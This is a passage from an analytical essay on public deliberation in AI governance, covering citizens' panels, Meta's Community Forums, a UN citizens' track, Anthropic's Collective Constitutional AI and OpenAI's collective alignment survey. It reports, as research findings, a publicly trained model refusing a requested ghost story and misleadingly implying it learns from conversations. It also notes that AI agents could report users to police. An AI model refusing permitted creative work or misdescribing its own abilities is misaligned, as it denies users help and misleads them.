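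Petit and Oleart call the exercise "citizenwashing", meaning that it gave existing policy the appearance of public support. They found 14 mentions of worries about AI's risks in the panel's texts, but think that the final visions mostly favoured European competitiveness, private investment and low taxes. The charge of citizenwashing goes a little further than their evidence, which is stronger on what the organisers did than on why they did it. According to a text promoting the panel on the Press Club Brussels website, its members worried about deepfakes and the environment in ways that EU policy did not sufficiently address. The organisers are unlikely to have publicised this if they wanted only support for the policy. Oleart had criticised EU panels before he observed this one, and nobody ran a second panel with different experts to see whether it would reach other conclusions.

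It is hard to see what the panel could have changed. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met. Officials hoped that the panel would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which leaders adopted about a month after the citizens presented their results. A ministry representative promised to pass the work on to politicians. Petit and Oleart argue that the organisers never meant the panel to serve a concrete policy objective, and cite the organisers' statement that it was a "message to society, not just political players".

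Other panels have been regional or local. In 2025 a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland met in person for four full days to write proposals for the authorities and the wider community. The EPFL AI Center, part of the technical university in Lausanne, reports that organisers first surveyed residents of the region so that readers could compare the assembly's proposals with public opinion. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) points to US examples, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and a series of "common ground" panels in Utah.

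### Forums that companies pay for

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. Some of the projects gathered public input for training models. Meta's Community Forums have mainly been about how its products should behave.

Meta and James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University ran the first forum on generative AI online in October 2023, as a Deliberative Poll. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,545 participants in separate samples from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that Meta invited to observe, put attendance at over 800.

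Participants discussed what principles should govern the guidance chatbots offer and how chatbots should interact with people. The observer from Democracy Technologies listened to one group discuss AI companions. The first speaker had no objection as long as users knew what they were talking to. Another found the idea creepy, but added that such a companion might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution. Majorities eventually accepted chatbots that behave like humans or use past conversations to improve their answers, provided users are informed.

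Participants also became more favourable to AI. The share who thought it had a positive effect on their lives rose in all four countries, by 4 to 9 percentage points. After a second forum on generative AI in October 2024, the same figure was 8 to 12 points higher in Nigeria, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. A company that sells AI products has an interest in such a result. Participants may have learned about uses of AI that they had not known, or the briefing may have made AI look better by leaving things out. The increases alone do not show which happened, and unless they are compared with the change in a control group, they do not show that deliberation caused them. Participants in the American forum on human enhancement came out more worried than they went in, so deliberation does not always make people more favourable to a technology.

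The 2024 forum asked how AI agents should offer "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight. The wording focuses on how to personalise agents and leaves little room for people who don't want them to act unprompted at all.

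Keeping participants until the end is also difficult. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national poll connected with a Community Forum, in which 1,068 people answered the first survey and 271 completed the post-deliberation survey. Part of the difference comes from a control group that never deliberated. But if bored or suspicious people are more likely to leave, an initially representative sample will no longer represent the country by the end.

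In November 2025 Stanford extended the format to six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. This Industry-Wide Forum asked 503 people in the United States and India how companies should design and use AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants welcomed agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to local culture by asking users about their norms instead of guessing.

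Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance. The Belgian panel lacked this safeguard because it had no briefing materials. But the check happens before anyone deliberates, so it cannot replace an outside evaluation of the event and its results. Most public accounts of the company forums come from the companies, Stanford or their partners. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that analysed a sample of the 2023 discussions, was one of those partners.

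The sponsors also claim larger effects than they document. Fishkin said of the 2025 forum that the public was "actively" shaping the behaviour of AI agents. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underlined the importance of "our key focus areas", which suggests they confirmed what the company was already doing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes public consultation as a step towards understanding what people expect, but names no product or rule that Meta changed because of it. Meta may have made such changes without announcing them. Outsiders could judge whether a forum had an effect if the company stated beforehand which decision was open and what result would alter it. The Texas electricity companies, which answered to a regulator, came closer to doing this.

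### How the panels compare with Cohen's ideal

Four of Cohen's conditions are relevant to these panels: control of the agenda, the exchange of reasons, equality, and a result that participants treat as binding.

| Exercise | Who set the agenda | Were reasons exchanged? | Were participants equal? | Who was bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Organisers built the week around other people's events; members wrote the recommendations | Yes, with experts and each other | Within the panel, broadly; eleven people could represent few outsiders | Nobody |
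| Belgium, 2024 | The foreign ministry and its consultants | Yes, including before the final votes, though a moderator cut one question short | Equal votes, but organisers controlled the choice of experts | Nobody; the ministry promised to pass the results on |
| Meta's forums, 2023 and 2024 | Meta and Stanford | Yes, in small online groups, but without drafting proposals together | Equal weight in the survey; Meta had far more influence over the topic | Nobody |
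| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | The organisers chose the subject; members wrote the proposals | Yes, over four days | As diverse a group as the format allowed | Nobody |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Stanford and the companies | Yes, as in Meta's forums | As in Meta's forums, with six companies | Nobody |

The exercises do best at exchanging reasons, which their organisers know how to arrange. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, doubts whether Deliberative Polls fully achieve even this. He thinks they amount to an interactive survey, because participants never work out a proposal together. That description fits the company forums, where people discussed proposals that others had written and then answered a questionnaire. But a private questionnaire protects someone who disagrees with her group from having to object openly, as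 she would if the group were drafting a common text.

The lack of a binding result also affects the quality of the reasoning. Like the earlier Deliberative Polls, these exercises cannot test Cohen's prediction that people will give up aims they cannot defend. People may approve costly safeguards more easily when they know that nothing depends on their answer.

Participants had the least control over the agenda. In Belgium the organisers asked what direction the EU should take in developing AI, so a member who thought it should not develop some systems at all had to argue against the question. Organisers have to set some limit, because 60 people cannot examine everything in three weekends. A wide agenda can also lead to proposals that are hard to carry out. Members of the People's Panel could recommend anything, and they began with an institution that would require a treaty. Meta's participants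 answered much narrower questions, and an engineer could use their answers.

### What participants ask for

Panels in different countries and with different sponsors make several of the same requests. Participants want to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and they want a human to keep control over serious decisions. They also want help understanding the technology, which came up in the Industry-Wide Forum's discussions as a condition of trust. Panels that address governments also raise worries about work and the environment, and sometimes ask for new bodies that include citizens.

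These requests vary widely in how specific they are. An employer could dismiss half the staff, give AI tools to the rest, and still claim to have followed "AI must assist humans, not replace them." The preference that agents get approval before completing an action is much easier to check, because a tester can ask an agent to transfer money and see whether it stops. But it leaves open whether buying a bus ticket needs the same approval as taking out a mortgage, and whether a user may switch the safeguard off.

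Vague recommendations are easier for governments to ignore. If citizens ask the EU to lead on responsible AI, almost any later policy will seem to respond to them. If a panel recommends a legal duty, a date and a responsible agency, journalists and voters can compare its recommendations with what the government does. Very few of the known results are this specific. The organisers bear much of the responsibility, since the Belgian organisers asked for a vision and companies used their forums to measure attitudes.

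Some of these findings may not have required deliberation. Rose cites a survey in which nearly eight in ten Americans already considered AI regulation urgent, and an ordinary poll could presumably have found that people dislike chatbots that pretend to be human. Deliberation seems to have added most when it led people to state the conditions under which they would accept a use of AI. A short survey would record only that someone distrusts AI with her savings, but after discussing safeguards with other people, she may be able to say what would change her answer.

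### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Campaigners have also tried to connect these panels to international decisions. Supporters launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in September 2024, with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race*. Around the same time, Connected by Data and two partners drew up options for a global assembly on AI. In February 2025, Missions Publiques and the Stanford lab announced a coalition that aims to involve more than 10,000 people worldwide.

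The most recent attempt is the Citizens' Track on AI Governance. Its supporters published a white paper on 6 July 2026, the day the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The central proposal is a "docking point", a fixed place in an international process where officials must receive the results of public deliberation and respond to them. Local groups would hold community assemblies and send their conclusions to officials through these docking points. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks leaders of international bodies to create the docking points, funders to pay for the assemblies, and practitioners to share good materials.

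A case book of more than 80 earlier exercises accompanies the proposal. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) gives a total of over 200,000 participants in more than 95 countries. The average is about 2,500 per exercise, so some must have been very large and are unlikely to have resembled a citizens' assembly. Davies says the evidence is clear that participation builds legitimacy and "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock", but the number of exercises shows only that people will take part. Some supporters also have an interest in finding that participation works. Citizens' Track on AI lists Missions Publiques as a supporter, and Petit and Oleart note that firms that run mini-publics have lobbied for more of them.

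CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Citizens' Track launched its paper at a breakfast roundtable, an official side event, and held a second meeting at the UN's Geneva headquarters two days later. In their summary, the diplomats who chaired the Dialogue identified four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN lists as the promise and wider implications of AI, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Citizen deliberation is not one of the four. The last area includes "multistakeholder engagement", but that usually means involving organisations such as companies, universities and campaign groups, not people chosen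 by lot.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as a start but said that opportunities for governments and others to engage directly "remained limited". Emrys Schoemaker, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, which hosted one of the campaign's events, said the week had left "industry and citizens outside the room". At a related meeting, participants told the Global Network Initiative that they could not see how anyone's contributions affected the outcome.

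The UN provided a room for the campaign but gave it no role in the Dialogue. Even a docking point would have had limited value in Geneva, because the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not make rules. A community assembly in Uganda could have its conclusions heard there without influencing any decision by a government or a developer. Davies and his colleagues might reply that the forum will matter more once governments grow used to it, and that a place is easier to gain while the procedure is still new.

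They now hope that hundreds of community assemblies will feed into the second Dialogue, which the UN plans to hold in New York in May 2027. In September 2026 they began workshops to design a toolkit for these assemblies. But Connected by Data (2026) acknowledged that, as of the end of July, the next steps had no dedicated budget.

### Is participation worth its cost?

In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that participation is expensive and that the burden can be unjust, because people with little spare time or money find it hardest to attend. He also argues that it duplicates existing institutions, since elected legislatures can pass laws and set up agencies to regulate AI, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Himmelreich would rather make those institutions more democratic,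 particularly the administrative bodies that apply the law, than build a parallel set of forums.

Belgium's panel is evidence for his argument. The European Parliament and national governments had already negotiated a detailed law on AI, with far more time and staff than 60 citizens had over three weekends. Paying participants and covering their travel removes some of the injustice, but makes the panel even more expensive.

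Rose, who worked on governance and policy at Meta, gives the usual reply. He thinks that American legislators lack expertise in AI and face pressure from special interests, which often results in paralysis. His example is Colorado, which repealed and replaced its pioneering AI law. In his view, panels can show politicians which problems the public cares about most, and experts can then work out the technical solutions. This resembles Christiano's division of labour and has the same difficulty, which is that technical work involves value judgements.

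If legislators do not understand AI, a panel of people who understand it no better will not help them much, and the money would be better spent on technical staff for a parliamentary committee. But legislators may also not know what people would accept after thinking about it, and a panel can tell them. If legislators lack the will to act, a panel can make their inaction more embarrassing, but only if enough voters hear about it. Rose claims that giving the public a permanent role produces better policy, and mentions that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020, after it adopted new digital tools for consultation. Higher trust does not show that policy improved, though, and Taiwan also elected a new government and handled the start of the Covid pandemic unusually well in those years, which could help explain the rise.

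Himmelreich's point about duplication is weaker for decisions that companies make about their own products. No legislature voted on whether a chatbot may present itself as a friend, so a company that asks 1,500 people at least gets some public input. But the company chooses the question and may disregard the answer. No elected legislature would accept that from a body it had asked to regulate a danger. A law could require developers to publish their reasons when they reject a panel's findings. This would cost little compared with running the panel, and it would give the participants some authority, backed by the legislature.

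## Can deliberation choose the values of an AI model?

Legislatures can regulate AI companies, but the companies write the rules for how a chatbot answers questions about abortion, suicide or conspiracy theories. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public for help with these rules.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, divides AI alignment into a technical part, getting a system to act on given values, and a normative part, deciding what those values should be. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that developers cannot avoid the normative part by letting a system learn values from human behaviour. Somebody still has to decide whose behaviour it learns from, and people often behave badly.

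Finding the true moral theory would not solve the problem either. People who reason carefully still disagree about how to live, so anyone who found the truth would fail to convince many others and would have to impose it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI that people could accept despite their wider moral disagreements. He considers three candidates.

One approach is to build on what people already agree about, such as human rights, which people of different religions endorse for different reasons. But the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, give an AI system little guidance on most questions. Rights to education or health care would give more, but fewer people accept them. Agreement can also be superficial. A review of 84 codes of AI ethics found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy.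 Gabriel warns that people may mean different things by such words. One person may use "fair" to mean free of bias, and another to mean that everyone shares the benefits.

Another candidate is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel expects them to choose safety. He thinks they might also want human control and limits on the gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose, perhaps even a rule that AI should benefit the worst-off most. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports experiments in which about 2,500 people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Participants who did not know their place in the group more often chose the principle of helping the worst-off member first. However, the experiments hid only people's positions,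 because an experiment cannot make people forget their moral or religious beliefs. Each participant also chose alone, which Habermas would not count as discourse.

The last candidate is to combine people's views, which Condorcet's cycles and Arrow's theorem make difficult. Gabriel distinguishes a system that continually adds up everyone's preferences from a democratic process in which people discuss and vote on the most general rules. He thinks the democratic process can add people's actual endorsement of the result, which the other candidates lack. He suggests combining the three candidates rather than choosing one. Any process should be fair and inclusive, give detailed guidance, and leave room to correct moral errors that nearly everyone now makes.

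In a later essay, Gabriel argued that AI systems must meet a standard of public justification when they become part of a society's basic institutions. *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which he wrote with Geoff Keeling, applies a similar standard to two common accounts of alignment: that a model should follow human intentions, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling object that both are incomplete and give too little weight to whether a model's behavior can be justified to the people it affects. Suppose a landlord asks a model to draft a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving. Following the landlord's intentions would ignore the tenant, and being helpful to the landlord would conflict with being harmless to the tenant. Gabriel and Keeling would instead align models with principles produced by a fair process.

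This brings alignment close to Habermas and Cohen, but it matters whether the process has to take place. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel, propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system should use rules of thumb to approximate the agreement that affected people would reach, because real agreement is slow and expensive. A model that has two seconds to answer must rely on some such estimate. But the estimate is a poor basis for choosing the general principles, because the tenant cannot reject an agreement that a model has only estimated for her.

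### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model with a written list of principles. The model produces pairs of answers, and an AI system judges which answer in each pair fits a principle better. These judgements replace many that paid human raters would make. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the scattered choices of raters.

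In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write the list of principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe the result was the first language model trained on principles supplied by the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without this filter had produced many useless answers. The filter probably improved the statements, but it excluded people who pay no attention to AI and may still be affected by it.

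Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that the model could not do this. That was true of a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with access to email can report its user to the police, so the question now matters in practice.

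To choose among the remaining statements, software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. It scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which is the estimated share of group A that agrees multiplied by the share of group B that agrees:

score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B).

If 95 per cent of the larger group and half of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has the support of nearly 80 per cent of all participants but scores only 0.475. The organisers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas. They matched the number in Anthropic's own constitution to make training more likely to work and the two models easier to compare. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other (0.72) would just have missed it. With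 a longer list, less popular ideas would also have become principles.

Finally, the organisers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This gave 75 principles. About half of the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

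Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The last two rows of the table show Elo scores, which use a rating system from chess and are based on which model's answers human raters preferred.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | 75 | 58 |
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
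| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The models were about equally capable. Raters found the one trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, but the gap was only 22 points, which means they would prefer it about 53 per cent of the time. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, particularly on disability. Huang and colleagues think this supports public participation. The results do show that participation need not make a model worse. But the reduction in bias may have come from the principle about disability, which Anthropic's staff could have written themselves, so it is weak evidence that a public process produces better principles than a careful company would.

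The public model's answers to opinion polls were also slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. This need not conflict with what the public wants, since people may well want a chatbot to stay out of politics even if they have political opinions themselves.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public one, but it said in 2024 that it had added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution because of this research. The thousand participants therefore influenced a product used by millions, but Anthropic decided which of their principles to adopt.

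### OpenAI asks about cases

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. Each person looked at 5 to 20 requests that a user might make, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the requests and generated the answers, three of which it designed to cover a range of opinions. It did not ask participants to propose rules or to read the Spec.

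OpenAI then asked a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The figure of 80 per cent is hard to interpret. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers, choosing at random would have matched people half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences. The model may have agreed with participants partly because of that training, regardless of what the Spec required.

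OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and checked whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one researcher cannot read responses from a million people.

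OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others as wrong in principle or impractical. It was less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, especially those it sets for the whole platform. OpenAI lists among the study's limitations that it did not show participants the final proposals and that so much automation may not provide enough legitimacy.

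### Who writes the current rules

Neither exercise let the public write a developer's rules. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants from Claude. A small group of employees, led by the philosopher Amanda Askell, wrote it. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, but it did not report a public vote or panel.

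OpenAI records more public involvement. It published the first Model Spec in 2024, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes a major revision partly to outside feedback. While preparing that revision, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document that outsiders can use as a reference point for criticising the company.

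| Developer | Rules for its models | Who wrote them | Public input on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Employees, with comments from experts and Claude models | One principle in an earlier version, from the 2023 experiment |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, revised repeatedly since 2024 | Employees | General feedback, pilot studies, and changes after the 2025 survey |
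| Google | Policy guidelines for its Gemini app | Employees | None apparent |
| Meta | Internal standards for chatbots, which Reuters obtained in 2025 | Legal, policy and engineering staff | Community Forums, with no documented change to the standards |
| xAI | Published standing instructions for Grok | Employees | None apparent |

Meta's case shows why publishing AI standards matters even when the public has no part in writing them. According to Reuters, Meta's internal standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after a journalist asked about them. Someone outside the company had to read the passages, but it didn't take a panel to see that they were wrong.

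### Votes without an exchange of reasons

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) gives two reasons for choosing principles through open discussion. The principles are legitimate only if people have a recognised right to speak about them, and discussion can bring up considerations that any one group would miss. The American and OpenAI exercises let some people express their views but involved very little discussion.

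Polis participants could write a statement and vote on other people's, but they could not ask each other for their reasons, so by the standards of deliberative democracy the process was mostly aggregation. Huang and colleagues see Polis as a mixture of aggregation and deliberation, because participants suggest the options and meet ideas they had not thought of. These features do distinguish it from an ordinary poll, but Huang and colleagues accept that letting participants deliberate could produce a more considered result.

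OpenAI's participants gave their reasons only to OpenAI. The company's reviewers then made the final decision, and they weighed considerations that the participants had never been told about, such as whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. This may be an excellent reason to reject what the participants wanted. But Cohen's ideal would require OpenAI to present it to them, since some might have changed their minds and others might have suggested a narrower rule.

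Aggregation also has advantages here. It can include a thousand people, who could not all talk to each other, and Polis hides participants' accents and jobs, which answers part of Sanders's complaint about who sounds reasonable. In the company forums that Stanford helped run, a similar number of people discussed such questions in small online groups, though they did not write any rules.

A different objection concerns minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the public constitution as a kind of majority rule. The selection method was stricter than that, because a statement could pass only if at least 72 per cent of each group supported it. But the method protects only the minorities that the software detects. Suppose a tenth of each group opposes a statement and everyone else agrees with it. The statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes, even if that tenth are the people it would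 affect most. The organisers could not balance the sample by race, and for privacy reasons they did not analyse votes by demographic group, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compare ways of choosing a few opinions to represent a whole discussion, and warn that methods that seek consensus can erase minority views. One alternative borrows a guarantee from the theory of elections. If organisers choose ten statements, then whenever a tenth of the participants agree on some statement, at least one of those participants must support one of the ten chosen. A few very popular statements can satisfy this guarantee, so Hafid and colleagues add stronger conditions that spread representation evenly across the statements and avoid near-duplicates.

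This would improve a report that tells officials what people think, because a report can contain opposite opinions. It would help less with a constitution. Participants in the American experiment voted on one statement that put the common good above individual rights, and on another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the organisers left both out. Including both would have represented more people, but the model would have had to choose between them in each conversation with no guidance. To provide that guidance, participants would have had to discuss when the common good should come first and when liberty should, and Polis did not let them.

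### What a phrase leaves open

The public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote a ghost story. People who voted for the principle may have been thinking of chatbots that threaten their users, and probably few of them wanted to ban horror fiction. In a ten-minute discussion, somebody would probably have asked about ghost stories, and the group could have changed the wording.

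Another principle favoured answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the other model correctly said that it could not. The public model said that more data made it smarter, which could easily mislead a user into thinking that it was learning from their conversation, even though the public had also repeatedly asked for honesty. Huang and colleagues chose these single answers because the models differed, so they do not show how often this happened. They do illustrate how people can agree on a phrase without agreeing on what a model should do.

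Other experiments had the same problem. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and most of the teams tried to produce general principles. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* objects that it is often unclear whether an answer upholds a principle, or what to do when two principles conflict. For example, a principle that calls for "all sides of a situation" does not specify which questions have more than one side. The public model said firmly that the moon landings were real. When asked about climate change, it first said that it did not make judgements, then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus.

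Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue more generally, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and Constitutional AI all fail where people reasonably disagree about morality, because none of them gives a model's controversial answers enough justification or legitimacy. One reply is that a model can decline to take sides, as the public constitution seems to prefer. This works for a question about abortion policy, but less well when a pregnant teenager asks where she can get an abortion, because refusing to answer also affects what happens to her.

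Another reply is that a single set of rules may be unnecessary. OpenAI lets users adjust a model's personality and suggests that future models could have several sets of defaults for people with different values. That would resolve many disagreements about tone, humour and perhaps erotica, but not those about third parties, since the person a user wants to deceive or harass did not choose the settings.

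Asking about particular answers, as OpenAI did, avoids the problem of vague phrases, but somebody then has to work out which general rule the rankings support, and OpenAI admits that this "is not an exact science". Participants also judged each case separately, so someone might have approved an erotic story without thinking about whether children could obtain one. A better process would have people propose a principle, see how it applies to twenty cases, revise it, and test it again. Huang and colleagues suggest part of this when they recommend showing participants examples of model behaviour.

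Even precise principles have no effect if training does not instil them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet tested how closely such models follow particular principles, and reports a test of this. It finds that the models followed negative principles (avoid this) better than positive ones (do this), although positive ones matched human preferences more closely. This would be a problem for the public constitution, because more than half of its principles are positive.

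### A public constitution with its own courts

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri offers a more ambitious answer in "Public Constitutional AI" (2024). He thinks that Anthropic's method makes a model's general principles visible but does not let anyone see how they lead to a particular answer, and that a company's list lacks the authority of rules that a political community has given itself. He proposes that ordinary citizens and other affected groups deliberate on a constitution for AI, so that the public is its author. AI courts would then decide how the constitution applies to disputed cases, and developers would use those decisions in training.

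The courts are the most useful part of this proposal because they would decide how general phrases apply to particular cases. A court could rule, for example, that "least scary" does not cover a ghost story someone has asked for. It would give its reasons in public, and the ruling would become an example for the next model. Citizens who disliked a line of rulings could amend the constitution. This is close to Habermas's picture, in which the public argues and institutions decide. It would also let outsiders complain without having to interest a journalist.

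It would also be hard to set up. Courts decide slowly and only when someone brings a case, while people have millions of conversations a day with a popular model. Judges would therefore have to choose disputes that represent many others, which would give them a lot of power. The constitution also wouldn't belong to a single political community. People in Texas, Turkey and Thailand may use the same model, and under the discourse principle (D) all of them count if its answers affect them. National constitutions would fit existing democracies better, but they would let an authoritarian government write its own and present it as the will of the people. Unless a law required developers to train on the result, they could also adopt only the parts that suit them, as they have with earlier public input.

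### Public aims and expert rules

Andrew Konya and his colleagues would have the public decide less. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), they propose that the public state what a model should achieve in some area and that experts write detailed rules for achieving it. Another AI system then scores the model's answers against the rules, and developers can train the model on those scores. Konya and his colleagues tried this with conversations about mental health. They found aims that about 96 per cent of Americans supported, and mental health professionals turned these into rules. The resulting scores closely matched the judgements of human experts, with a correlation of 0.84.

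This is Christiano's division of labour applied to a chatbot, and it suits mental health fairly well. Most people know that they want a model to keep a suicidal person safe and treat her with respect, but few know what the model could say that is likely to do that. The professionals' rules are also specific enough to check, which the public constitution's principles often were not.

Technical work still requires value judgments. For example, a model that urges users to call a crisis line at the first hint of suicide will catch more emergencies, but it will also alienate people who only wanted to talk. The experts who write the rule have to decide which mistake is worse, and 96 per cent support for safety and respect does not settle that question. Such high agreement may even be a warning sign, because aims that almost nobody opposes probably leave the difficult trade-offs to whoever writes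 the rules.

Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting affected people choose a system's norms with deferring to experts in ethics. They conclude that neither may be enough alone, and favour combining expert judgement with public participation and safeguards against monopoly. The safeguards matter because one developer's mistakes do less damage when people can switch to a model with different values. If a single company supplied every school and hospital, the wording of its rules would begin to matter as much as a law.

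A simple improvement to all of these methods would be to return the drafted rules to the participants before training, with examples of the answers each rule would produce and the experts' reasons for choosing it. Participants could then object, for example, that a rule about suicide would have driven them away when they needed help, and the experts would have to answer them or change the rule. This step would add weeks to a process that now ends when the survey closes, and developers who release a new model every few months may not want to wait.

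## Can an AI system run or replace the deliberation?

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give an example of how slow public consultation can be. In the early 2000s, Americans began to worry that the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair, for instance to older patients. Replacing the rules took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new algorithm, which weighs ten factors.

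James Fishkin describes the general difficulty as a trilemma among political equality (each person's voice counts the same), mass participation and careful deliberation. The usual methods achieve at most two of these democratic goals.

| Method | Equality | Mass participation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Open online forum | No, because organised groups can dominate | Yes | Sometimes |
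| Deliberative Poll | Yes | No | Yes |

The obstacle is mostly time, since a thousand people sharing an hour equally would get less than four seconds each. Organisers can divide them into small groups, but then each person hears only a few others, and somebody has to combine what the groups said. Language models can process text quickly, so researchers have tried using them to do this.

### How the Habermas Machine works

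The best-known attempt comes from Google DeepMind, where Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that they named the Habermas Machine. It works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. One question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long and usually includes reasons.
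2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. Participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
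6. Each participant privately criticises the selected statement. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and participants rank those too.
7. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

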